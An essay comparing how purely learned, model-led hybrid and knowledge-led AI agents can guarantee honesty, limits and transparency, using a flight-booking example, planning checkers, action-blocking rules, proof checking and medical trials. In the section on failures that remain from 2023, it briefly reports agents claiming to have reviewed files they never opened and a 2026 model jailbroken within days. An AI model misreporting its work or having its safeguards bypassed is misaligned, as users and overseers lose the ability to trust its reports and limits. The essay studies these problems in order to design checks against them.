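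A planner needs a more thorough check. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, proposed a loop with separate checkers:

1. The language model proposes a complete plan.
2. The checkers test whether each action is possible when its turn comes, whether the plan reaches the goal and whether it respects any other constraints.
3. If a check fails, the program sends the model a description of the problem, and the model tries again.
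4. The loop ends when a plan passes every check or the program reaches its limit on attempts.

Suppose the model plans to give up the passenger's old seat and then buy a new one. A checker that requires the passenger to hold a seat at all times would reject the plan and identify the step that breaks the rule. The model could then change the plan to buy the new seat first.

Kambhampati and colleagues cite tests in which only about 12% of GPT-4's unaided plans would have worked. With up to 15 rounds of feedback from a checker, GPT-4 solved 82% of problems about stacking blocks and 70% of problems about delivering packages. When the researchers disguised the block problems with meaningless names, GPT-4 solved only about 10%. The checker was as accurate on the disguised problems, but it couldn't help much when the model rarely proposed a good plan.

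GPT-4 is an old model, so the figures are a poor guide to how much a checker would help current ones. But whichever model is used, any plan that passes is guaranteed to be correct according to the checker's description of the world. If that description omits the airline's rule that passengers can't hold two seats on the same day, the checker will approve a plan that the airline rejects.

The guarantee disappears if the checker is a language model. Liu and colleagues describe the Modular Agentic Planner, which has six modules based on functions of the brain's prefrontal cortex. One breaks up the task, another proposes actions, and another looks for errors. The planner does well on puzzles that take many steps, but a language model runs each module, so the module that looks for errors can also make mistakes.

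### Rules that block actions

A checker can also examine each action just before the agent takes it. *AgentSpec* (2025) introduces a small language in which users and organizations can write such rules. Each rule has three parts:

- **Trigger:** the event that activates the rule, such as a payment
- **Condition:** what the program tests, such as whether the amount exceeds a threshold
- **Enforcement:** what happens if the condition holds, such as asking the user for confirmation

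The software around the model applies the rule, so the model can't bypass it. In tests, *AgentSpec* prevented more than 90% of unsafe actions by programming agents and all the hazardous actions in a set of robot tasks. The checks took only milliseconds. Blocking actions doesn't necessarily reduce how many tasks an agent completes, as Olieslagers and colleagues found when they tested the assistant Fo with and without guardrails.

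People or a model still have to write the rules. Rules written by OpenAI's o1 model identified about 87% of the risky code. Using a model could save a company a lot of work, but its staff would need to look for risky code that the rules missed.

The two kinds of hybrid can overlap. DIARC is a cognitive architecture for robots, with explicit methods for planning and acting. *Bridging Cognitive Robotics and Generative AI Protocols* (Scheutz and Krause, 2026) makes DIARC's actions available as tools that language-model agents can call. The language model decides when to call a tool, and DIARC then uses its explicit methods to plan and carry out the action.

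### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics has the most complete checkers. Lean is a programming language that lets people or AI systems write proofs in steps small enough for a computer to verify. If any step doesn't follow, Lean rejects the proof, however persuasive it looks. So an AI system can make thousands of bad attempts without misleading anyone, as long as people accept only what passes.

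In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). A computer had checked the proof, so people could trust it without following everything the agents tried, which no person could have done.

A proof checker doesn't check whether a theorem is the one people care about. OpenAI's proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. In November, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a proof that needs no outside force. A checker could approve both proofs, but a person has to read the two theorem statements to see that they differ.

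A travel request can't be specified as completely as a mathematical statement. A developer can write "the total must not exceed $400" precisely enough for a program to check, but not "the trip should be reasonably pleasant". Checkers in everyday agents therefore cover only part of what the user wants.

### The $400 limit in three designs

Suppose the passenger means the $400 to cover everything, including a checked bag. The seat costs $385. The airline's page marks the bag as "included", but the airline adds $40 at payment.

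In the first design, the limit is only an instruction to a language model, and nothing outside the model enforces it. The model may notice that the total on the payment page is now $425 and ask the passenger, or it may click "pay".

In the second design, a rule in the payment tool adds up all charges for the trip and blocks any unapproved charge that would take the total above $400. The tool checks the amount the airline is about to charge, so the word "included" makes no difference. It blocks the $425 payment and prompts the passenger for approval. The guarantee holds only if every payment goes through the tool and the tool can identify which charges belong to the trip.

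In the third design, a knowledge-led agent has a plan for buying a ticket with two preconditions. It must know the total price, and that price must be at most $400 unless the passenger has approved more. If the page had no information about bags, the agent would have to find out the fee before starting the purchase, unless its designer let it assume there was no fee when it found none. But the page lists bags as "included", so the agent records a bag fee of $0 and a total of $385. Both preconditions hold, so it starts the purchase.

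| Design | What it guarantees | The bag is "included", but the airline adds $40 at payment | The airline bills the bag later as "airport services" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to a model | Nothing | The model may notice and ask, or it may pay | The model probably never sees the charge |
| Rule in the payment tool | No charge that the tool assigns to the trip takes the total above $400 without approval | The tool blocks the payment and asks | The charge gets through if it bypasses the tool or the tool doesn't connect it to the trip |
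| Precondition in a plan | The agent won't start a purchase unless its records contain a total of at most $400 or the passenger's approval | The agent starts the purchase because its records contain the wrong total | The agent has already bought the ticket using the wrong total |

The precondition fails in the first case, but it leaves the clearest record. An investigator could trace the $385 to the bag fee of $0, and that fee to the word "included" on the airline's page. The payment tool's log would contain the amount and the blocked charge, but not why the agent expected to pay less.

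A developer can combine the three designs. The plan would make the agent look for missing fees before it chooses a flight, the payment tool would catch a wrong total, and a language model might notice small print that neither covers. All three could still miss a charge that the airline bills directly to the card two days later, which the passenger would then find on the card statement.

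## Whether machine learning alone can supply trustworthiness

Nirenburg and colleagues, who build the knowledge-led agents called LEIAs, argue that machine learning alone can't make an agent trustworthy in critical work. Their argument is mostly about explanation, and it runs roughly as follows:

1. In critical work, people should depend on an agent only if it can explain its decisions.
2. An explanation has to give the real causes of a decision. A plausible story that the system produces afterward doesn't count.
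3. Systems that get their behavior from machine learning can't give such explanations.
4. Agents that reason over explicit knowledge can.
5. So developers should build agents for critical work around explicit knowledge, and use machine learning only where nobody needs an explanation or where mistakes do little harm.

Nirenburg and colleagues object only to learned systems that act on their own in critical domains. They accept GPS, machine translation and search engines, which people happily use without explanations. They also accept learned systems that read X-rays, as long as these assist experts who know their weaknesses. An agent that rebooks flights is a borderline case, because a bad connection is rarely a disaster but the agent spends money on its own.

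### Whether people need an explanation

People depend on many things that nobody can explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and it's still unclear why lithium stabilizes mood. Doctors had good reason to use both because patients got better.

Explanations can also mislead. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return. This theory was plausible, and it took a series of clinical trials to show it was false.

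An explanation is better evidence in fields where people understand the causes almost completely. An engineer can calculate why a bridge will hold a given load, and the calculation is a good reason to drive across it. Much of a booking agent's work is closer to engineering than to medicine. The airline wrote its own fare rules, so they fully explain why a ticket is nonrefundable, and users can reasonably expect the agent to give that explanation. But when the agent predicts whether a passenger will make a tight connection, a record of good predictions is better evidence than an explanation.

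A large trial in breast cancer screening shows how much a machine learning system can achieve without explanations for its output. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to screening with or without AI (*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*). In the group without AI, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, a program sent low-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and highlighted suspicious areas.

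| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The difference in the number of cancers diagnosed between screenings could easily be due to chance. But the trial mainly tested whether AI would avoid increasing this number much, and the results make an increase of more than 18% unlikely. An earlier analysis of the trial found that AI cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%. The program could show a radiologist where to look, but highlighting a spot doesn't explain why the program flagged it.

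Nirenburg and colleagues could reply that this system assists doctors and doesn't act alone. Gommers agrees that the trial doesn't support replacing doctors, since at least one radiologist still read every mammogram, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026). The reply is only partly convincing, because when the program rated a mammogram as low-risk, that decision removed the second reader the woman would otherwise have had.

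Eye screening is a harder case for the argument. IDx-DR is a learned system that examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes. US regulators authorized it in 2018, and no doctor reviews the image before the patient gets a result. In a trial with 900 patients, it detected 87.2% of cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of patients without the disease, so it missed about one case in eight. A less accurate screener can still help if people otherwise go unscreened. Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, tested autonomous screening in a randomized trial. The screening raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed screening to 100%, according to *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints*.

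The arrangements around IDx-DR replace some of what an explanation would provide. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* notes that the system only decides who should see a specialist, and that its manufacturer accepts liability by contract, which is still rare. Its task also barely changes, so its past performance is a good guide to how it will do with the next patient. An agent that follows requests in ordinary language keeps encountering new websites and problems on which it has no record, so Nirenburg and colleagues' demand for explanations is much more reasonable for such an agent.

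A model can also have a good record despite having learned a dangerous pattern. One neural network predicted deaths from pneumonia more accurately than the alternatives, but it rated patients with asthma as lower risk than other pneumonia patients. Hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which is why more of them survived. A hospital that used the ratings to decide whom to send home could have killed some of them. The researchers preferred a less accurate model because they could read it and correct the weight it gave to asthma. Testing the network on the decision the hospital wanted to make might also have exposed the problem, but only if someone had thought of that test.

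Some writers have called the preference for interpretable systems a potentially "lethal prejudice", because patients may be harmed by the additional mistakes these systems make. *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) defends interpretability against this charge. The pooled experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues analyzed give this defense little support, since explanations brought no significant benefit on average. But many explanations of learned systems are approximations that another program generates afterward, and Nirenburg and colleagues reject explanations of this kind.

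Their proposal also contains a tension. They intend LEIAs to assist people who "bear ultimate responsibility" for decisions. If a learned system that reads X-rays doesn't have to explain its output because it only assists such a person, then a learned agent that proposes a flight and waits for approval shouldn't have to either. The exemption does require users to understand the system's weaknesses, which a radiologist is much more likely to do than a new user of a booking agent.

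### Real causes and good reasons

People often don't know the causes of their own decisions. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings in a row. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, but when the researchers asked why, none mentioned position. An agent does much the same thing when it picks a search result because it is at the top, then gives its arrival time as the reason.

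Lenat and Marcus acknowledge that they are setting a higher standard for machines than people usually apply to each other. This may seem unfair if we trust colleagues who give false accounts of their reasons, but they point out that we already expect this standard in science and for important decisions about health or money. We can also predict colleagues in other ways, because we know roughly what people notice and want. A language model's abilities and mistakes are less familiar, so when it gives a false account of its reasons, the user has fewer other ways to predict what it will do.

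But Nirenburg and colleagues' own examples suggest that many users don't need to know how the decision-maker reasoned. In one, a doctor tells a patient, "You feel tired because of an iron deficiency." This explains why the patient is tired without describing how the doctor reached the diagnosis. A learned system can offer the same explanation, and a blood test would check it in either case.

The real causes of a decision matter more to someone who has to predict or repair the system than to an end user. A developer needs to know whether a booking agent favors one airline, and an investigator needs to know why it spent $480. Nirenburg and colleagues want explanations mainly for end users and treat their value to developers as a separate concern. Their requirement that explanations give real causes seems easier to defend if the explanations are mainly for developers.

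### Whether learned systems will stay unexplainable

Nirenburg and colleagues write that generative AI techniques "are, and will remain, unexplainable". This claim is largely right about the present. Anthropic's tracing gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of prompts. Also, a passenger who wants to know why the agent chose the 9:40 departure can't wait for such research.

The prediction is much weaker. The evidence for it is that research on explainable AI mostly produces after-the-fact rationales, which may have no causal connection to the decision. That is a fair criticism of those methods, but it doesn't apply to experiments that suppress a concept inside a model and observe whether its behavior changes. Those experiments can identify causes, though so far only a few at a time.

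Some of what researchers find inside models also resembles concepts that people use. In *Evaluating LLM Alignment With Human Trust Models*, Debnath, Cranefield and colleagues (2026) used contrasting prompts to find how GPT-J-6B, a small, older model, represents trust in its internal activity. They then compared this representation with concepts from five theories of human trust. It was closest to Castelfranchi's theory, which explains trust through the beliefs and goals of the person who trusts. The result shows that the model contains an organized concept of trust, but not that it uses this concept when deciding whether to believe a website.

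A more defensible premise is that nobody can yet give a complete and faithful account of a language model's decision when its user needs one. This is enough to support an argument about the agents now on sale, but not one about how developers must always build agents.

*Mutual Trust in Human–AI Teams Relies on Metacognition* (2025) later extended the group's case beyond explanation to metacognition, an agent's ability to monitor and reason about its own thinking. The chapter argues that trust between people and agents depends on metacognition, and that the kind they need requires explicit knowledge, including memories of past events. Learned agents have a limited form of metacognition without being designed around explicit knowledge. In the Princeton study, their calibration improved more consistently than their ability to tell which tasks they would fail. This supports the claim that metacognition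 is a weakness of learned agents, but not that explicit knowledge is the only remedy.

### What explicit knowledge explains and what it costs

A knowledge-based agent can give a true account of its explicit reasoning, but most such agents also need learned parts. In the search for Danny's keys, the panels could show why a robot started in the entryway. If the robot had driven past the keys without recognizing them, the panels might have shown only that it found nothing there.

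Written knowledge can also be false, like Cyc's premise about the language of Vitoria. Being easy to correct helps after a mistake, but it doesn't prevent the mistake.

The most serious practical objection is the labor of writing the knowledge down, and Cyc is the longest test of whether people can do it. People spent 2,000 person-years, or about four million working hours, producing more than 25 million axioms. That averages around ten minutes each, which is quite fast for a rule the system can use indefinitely, but there were an enormous number to write. Hiring more people didn't solve the problem, because Cycorp found that larger teams generally got less done in total.

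Cyc also needed more work when the team applied it to a new subject. Lenat and Marcus explain that it sometimes got the right answers but took too long. The team would then show Cyc's reasoning to experts, ask how they avoided so many steps, and write another specialized reasoner based on what the experts said.

Cyc helped to explain links between genes and diseases, and according to Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?*, it inspired projects such as Google's Knowledge Graph, which holds more than 500 billion facts. But four decades of work didn't produce the general reasoner its founders wanted. Leslie Kaelbling, a roboticist at MIT, told the magazine that Cyc "was trying to turn common sense into math" and that this was almost certainly a bad idea. Kaelbling does think explicit knowledge can help an AI system apply what it knows to new situations, but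 less so in subjects full of exceptions.

Nirenburg's group can reasonably say that its approach avoids some of Cyc's difficulties. *Knowledge Engineering in the Long Game of Artificial Intelligence* praises Cyc's scale but criticizes its "sea of assertions" as hard to reason with. The group's ontology is far smaller and mostly general, and the researchers add detailed scripts for particular applications, such as a simulator that trains doctors. This makes the work manageable, but a company would have to pay for new scripts whenever it wanted the agent to do a new kind of job.

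Language models could greatly reduce the work this takes. In Lenat and Marcus's plan, a model would translate statements into Cyc's formal language, and Cyc would repair each translation and check whether it could already prove or disprove the statement. Cyc can also turn its existing rules into English, so the model could practice translating them back and compare its answers with the originals. Oruganti and colleagues cite their group's work on using language models to acquire knowledge for LEIAs. The agent proposed in *Using Natural Language for Human-Robot Collaboration in the Real World* can ask a person to confirm a fact from a language model before acting on it.

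Somebody still has to check the results. Suppose a language model drafts 10,000 rules about airline tickets and 3% are wrong. At ten minutes a rule, checking them all would take one person about ten months. At one minute a rule, it would take about a month, but the reviewer would probably miss more of the 300 errors. Either review looks affordable for a company with many customers, and the company can do most of the checking before anyone relies on the rules. AI systems now write long mathematical proofs in a formal language, so GPT-3's garbled translation in 2023 is a poor guide to current models.

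Using language models to make knowledge easier to encode would remove one of the main objections to knowledge-led agents, but it would also make the agents depend more on machine learning. An agent's explanations would still accurately report the rules it followed, but the truth of those rules would depend on the language model and on how patiently people reviewed its output.

### The bitter lesson

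Even if explicit knowledge were easy to supply, building agents around it might be a mistake. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that researchers since the 1950s have repeatedly tried to give computers human insights about the world, and that systems using more data and computing power have repeatedly beaten the programs they built, such as chess programs based on human strategy. Sutton told *Scientific American* in 2025 that the lesson still holds, and that adding "a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake".

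The record of learned agents since then supports Sutton on capability. Systems built around language models handle requests in ordinary language far better than any earlier knowledge-based system, and a team of such agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem. A system that relies on a hand-written dictionary would probably struggle to compete with them.

But Sutton's lesson is about how well systems perform, and better performance doesn't necessarily make them easier to predict, correct or investigate. A company could accept somewhat worse performance in return for being able to find out why its agent refused a refund.

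The lesson also applies better to some kinds of explicit knowledge than to others. Stockfish, the strongest chess program, combines a neural network with an explicit tree of legal moves. People wrote the rules into the program, and the network learned to judge positions. Learning the rules from data as well could introduce errors, such as allowing bishops to move sideways.

A passenger sets a $400 limit just by stating it, and a store can likewise decide to shorten its refund period to 14 days. These are like the rules of chess, and more data can't improve on them. Knowing which flight the passenger will like, or what "the telly I got for my mum" means, is more like judging a chess position, which learned systems are good at.

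Explicit structure may also help when data or energy is limited. Jiayuan Mao, then at MIT, told the same reporter about a system that answers questions such as whether one object is behind another. A neural network alone would need 700,000 examples to reach 99% accuracy. Mao needed only a tenth as many when the network just recognized the objects and an explicit program did the reasoning. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus describes a robot planner that combined the two approaches and used almost a hundred times less energy than a purely learned alternative. Marcus acknowledges that its developers built it for a particular purpose. The advantage might shrink in a system that had to handle any request.

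Nirenburg and colleagues' conclusion also has a logical gap. If people need true explanations for certain decisions, then something explicit has to make or control those decisions, but it doesn't follow that the whole agent has to be built around explicit knowledge. A payment tool that blocks charges above $400 can report the true reason it blocked one, even if a language model runs everything else.

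McShane and colleagues describe the usual kind of hybrid as "sprinkling knowledge into a machine learning black box". That description fits a model with a refund policy in its input, but not one with a payment tool that can overrule it. Model-led hybrids with such a tool are a third option, besides machine learning alone and knowledge-led agents, and the argument for knowledge-led agents doesn't rule them out.

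### Which failures from 2023 remain

Lenat and Marcus based part of their case on failures of 2023 chatbots, some of which are now mostly of historical interest. For example, they reported that ChatGPT said Romeo commits suicide at the end of *Romeo and Juliet*, then said there was no way to know whether Romeo dies during the play. Examples like this are not enough to support an argument against language models in late 2026.

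Their more general complaints have held up better. ChatGPT had invented a medical article, and lawyers had cited six court cases that didn't exist. Agents that search the web can now link to real sources, but agents still make things up. In Smyth and colleagues' tests, agents claimed to have reviewed files they had never opened.

Lenat and Marcus also called language models unstable, because the models' answers to the same kind of question changed from month to month. Instability between attempts is still easy to find, even in the model that did best on Li and colleagues' business tasks.

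Another complaint was that models made mistakes no person would make. A 2026 study of medical cases, reported in TechTarget's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning, study finds*, found a subtler version. Language models given complete information named the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time, but they failed to produce a suitable list of possible diagnoses more than 80% of the time. One would expect a doctor that good at final diagnosis to be much better at listing the possibilities. The list matters most early on, when the doctor has to decide which tests to order.

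Finally, attackers could make models misbehave with inputs that wouldn't fool a human, and they still can. In *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, Schneier discusses a 2026 model whose safeguards failed within days of its release.

Each of these problems is a reason to put checks around a language model, but none shows that the checks must control the agent. Knowledge-led agents might avoid some of the problems, but no one has tested them on nearly as wide a range of tasks as language models.

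### What counts as a hybrid

Gary Marcus, who wrote the 2023 paper with Lenat, now thinks the industry has conceded the argument. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, combines a language model with a lot of ordinary software. After its source code leaked in 2026, Marcus pointed in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* to a central part of the program, with 3,167 lines and 486 branch points, that uses explicit if-then rules to choose what to do next. He calls this classical symbolic AI and thinks Claude Code's success vindicates neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols and rules.

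Several readers of the newsletter disagreed. One replied to Marcus that this software only calls the language model and organizes its work, and "is not the brains of the operation". Another objected that, by such a loose standard, checking a password when someone logs in to ChatGPT would be neurosymbolic AI. These comments are anonymous, but their point is good. Schneier, a security expert, likewise describes the software around a model as ordinary code that is "typically not AI".

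Marcus also counts a model's use of code as symbolic AI doing part of the work. But a model can call, ignore or misuse a tool such as a calculator, so the tool does not control the decision as an explicit reasoner would. A check would have that control if the program could not continue until the calculation passed it.

The disagreement is partly about the word "neurosymbolic", which has no settled meaning. Belle and Marcus (2026), in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, describe neurosymbolic AI as a "broad church" and argue that it is the best route to systems that need structured knowledge and explanations. A definition that broad can include Claude Code, Cyc with a language model attached, and a LEIA, so it doesn't help anyone decide which of them to trust.

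Part of the explicit software in Claude Code runs the loop that turns a model into an agent, and the software can also enforce permissions. It doesn't contain the reasons why the model rewrote a particular function. Claude Code's success therefore supports the claim that a language model works better with explicit software around it, but not McShane and colleagues' stronger claim, because the language model still controls the agent.

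Explicit code isn't necessarily easy to understand, either. Marcus concedes that the symbolic part of Claude Code is a mess. Unlike with a neural network, a person could find out why it had taken a certain path through 486 branch points, but predicting the path in advance might be very difficult.

Some researchers who study autonomous agents took a position between these two in 2026. They would use a language model mainly to translate between ordinary and formal languages, and leave the demanding reasoning to programs whose methods have been proved correct. They don't expect ever-larger models to produce trustworthy autonomy, but they don't want to return to older symbolic agents either. Their design would offer much stronger guarantees than giving a model optional access to a calculator. The translation is the weak point, as it is in the restaurant chatbot built on s(CASP).

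### What each design can guarantee

A design guarantees against a failure if that failure can't happen as long as the explicit code is correct and the agent can't act without going through it. Training can make good behavior likely, sometimes very likely, but it can't guarantee it in this sense. The table compares a language model whose only safeguards are training and instructions with the two kinds of hybrid.

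| Property | Learned model with instructions only | Model-led hybrid | Knowledge-led hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared understanding | Will probably ask about some gaps | Can guarantee a question about any item on a required list | Can guarantee a question about anything its plan requires, but may misread the answer |
| Predictability and reliability | Often succeeds, with no guarantee for any one attempt | Can rule out specific errors, but not guarantee success | Can guarantee the same decision from the same recorded facts, but not that the facts are right |
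| Transparency | Its stated reasons may be false or incomplete | Can guarantee a record of actions and a true reason for each block | Can also guarantee true reasons for its explicit decisions, but not for what its learned parts did |
| Directability | Will probably stop or respect a limit | Can guarantee a stop or a limit | Can guarantee a stop or a limit |
| Honesty | Training makes it more likely | Can guarantee that figures in a report match the record | Can guarantee that a whole report matches its records, if no learned part rewrites it |
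| Loyalty | Training makes it more likely | Can block some disloyal actions, such as buying from a sponsor at a higher price | Can make its criteria open to inspection, including a preference for a sponsor |
| Accountability | Depends on who answers for the agent | Same, with better records | Same, with better records and reasons |

The main advantage of knowledge-led agents is that people can inspect the reasons for a decision. A company that has to justify every refund it refuses may find this worth paying for. These agents have no advantage in directability, because a stop button or spending limit works the same way on any agent, so a passenger who only wants the total to stay below $400 probably won't find them worth paying for.

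No design can guarantee loyalty or accountability, because both depend on people outside the agent. If a developer writes a rule to choose the airline that pays the highest commission, a knowledge-led agent will follow it. Anyone who can read the rules could discover this quickly, but the developer may not let customers see them.

Some methods can achieve a chosen success rate, though they can't guarantee that every decision is right. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025) describes KNOWNO, which uses conformal prediction to correct a language model's confidence. The developer collects past tasks with known answers and finds a cutoff that would have kept the right option on the agent's list in, say, 90% of them. On a new task, the agent acts if only one option passes the cutoff and asks a person if several do. The list will contain the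 right option about 90% of the time, provided that new tasks resemble the old ones. That rate may not hold for a booking agent when, for example, an airline introduces an unfamiliar kind of ticket.

The same review describes systems that combine a language model with a classical planner to guarantee that a plan is logically sound. An older robot, SayCan, chose among a language model's suggestions using learned scores of what it could physically do. It succeeded at 74% of kitchen tasks, twice as many as with the language model alone, but it offered no guarantee because both components were learned.

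### The missing comparison

No study seems to have compared a learned agent, a model-led hybrid and a knowledge-led hybrid with the same users and tasks. Oruganti and colleagues' ship experiment comes closest, but it had no independent users and no model-led hybrid.

A medical comparison is broader but measures only accuracy. DXplain is a diagnostic program built on explicit medical knowledge, in use since 1984. Feldman, Hoffer and colleagues (2025), in *Dedicated AI Expert System vs Generative AI With Large Language Model*, gave it and two language models the same patient cases. Becker's Hospital Review's *Traditional AI better at diagnosis* reports how often each listed the correct diagnosis for 36 cases:

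| | With laboratory results | Without laboratory results |
|---|---|---|
| DXplain | 72% | 56% |
| ChatGPT | 64% | 42% |
| Gemini | 58% | 39% |

With laboratory results, DXplain's lead over ChatGPT is three patients. The researchers work at the laboratory that developed DXplain, and companies have released much better language models since. Still, it's impressive that a program with origins in the 1980s could compete. Mass General Brigham, the hospital group where the researchers work, says they think combining DXplain with a language model is the best way forward.

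A trial of a mental health chatbot shows how researchers could include users. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health* randomly assigned 160 people to one of two versions of Woebot, a self-help program. One version was entirely rule-based, and the other was the same product with generative AI added. Neither the participants nor the researchers were supposed to know who had which version during the two weeks. Comparing two versions of one product isolates the effect of generative AI much better than comparing two companies' products would.

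Researchers could do the same with a booking agent. They would build three versions with the same screen and tools but different underlying designs. They would plant errors in some bookings, such as a bag fee that appears only at payment, and count how many errors each version avoided and how many its users caught. They could then secretly make one component worse, as Jacovi and colleagues suggest, and see whether people relied on the agent less. Wright and colleagues needed only 60 people for their convoy experiment, but detecting a smaller difference between two good hybrids would take many more.
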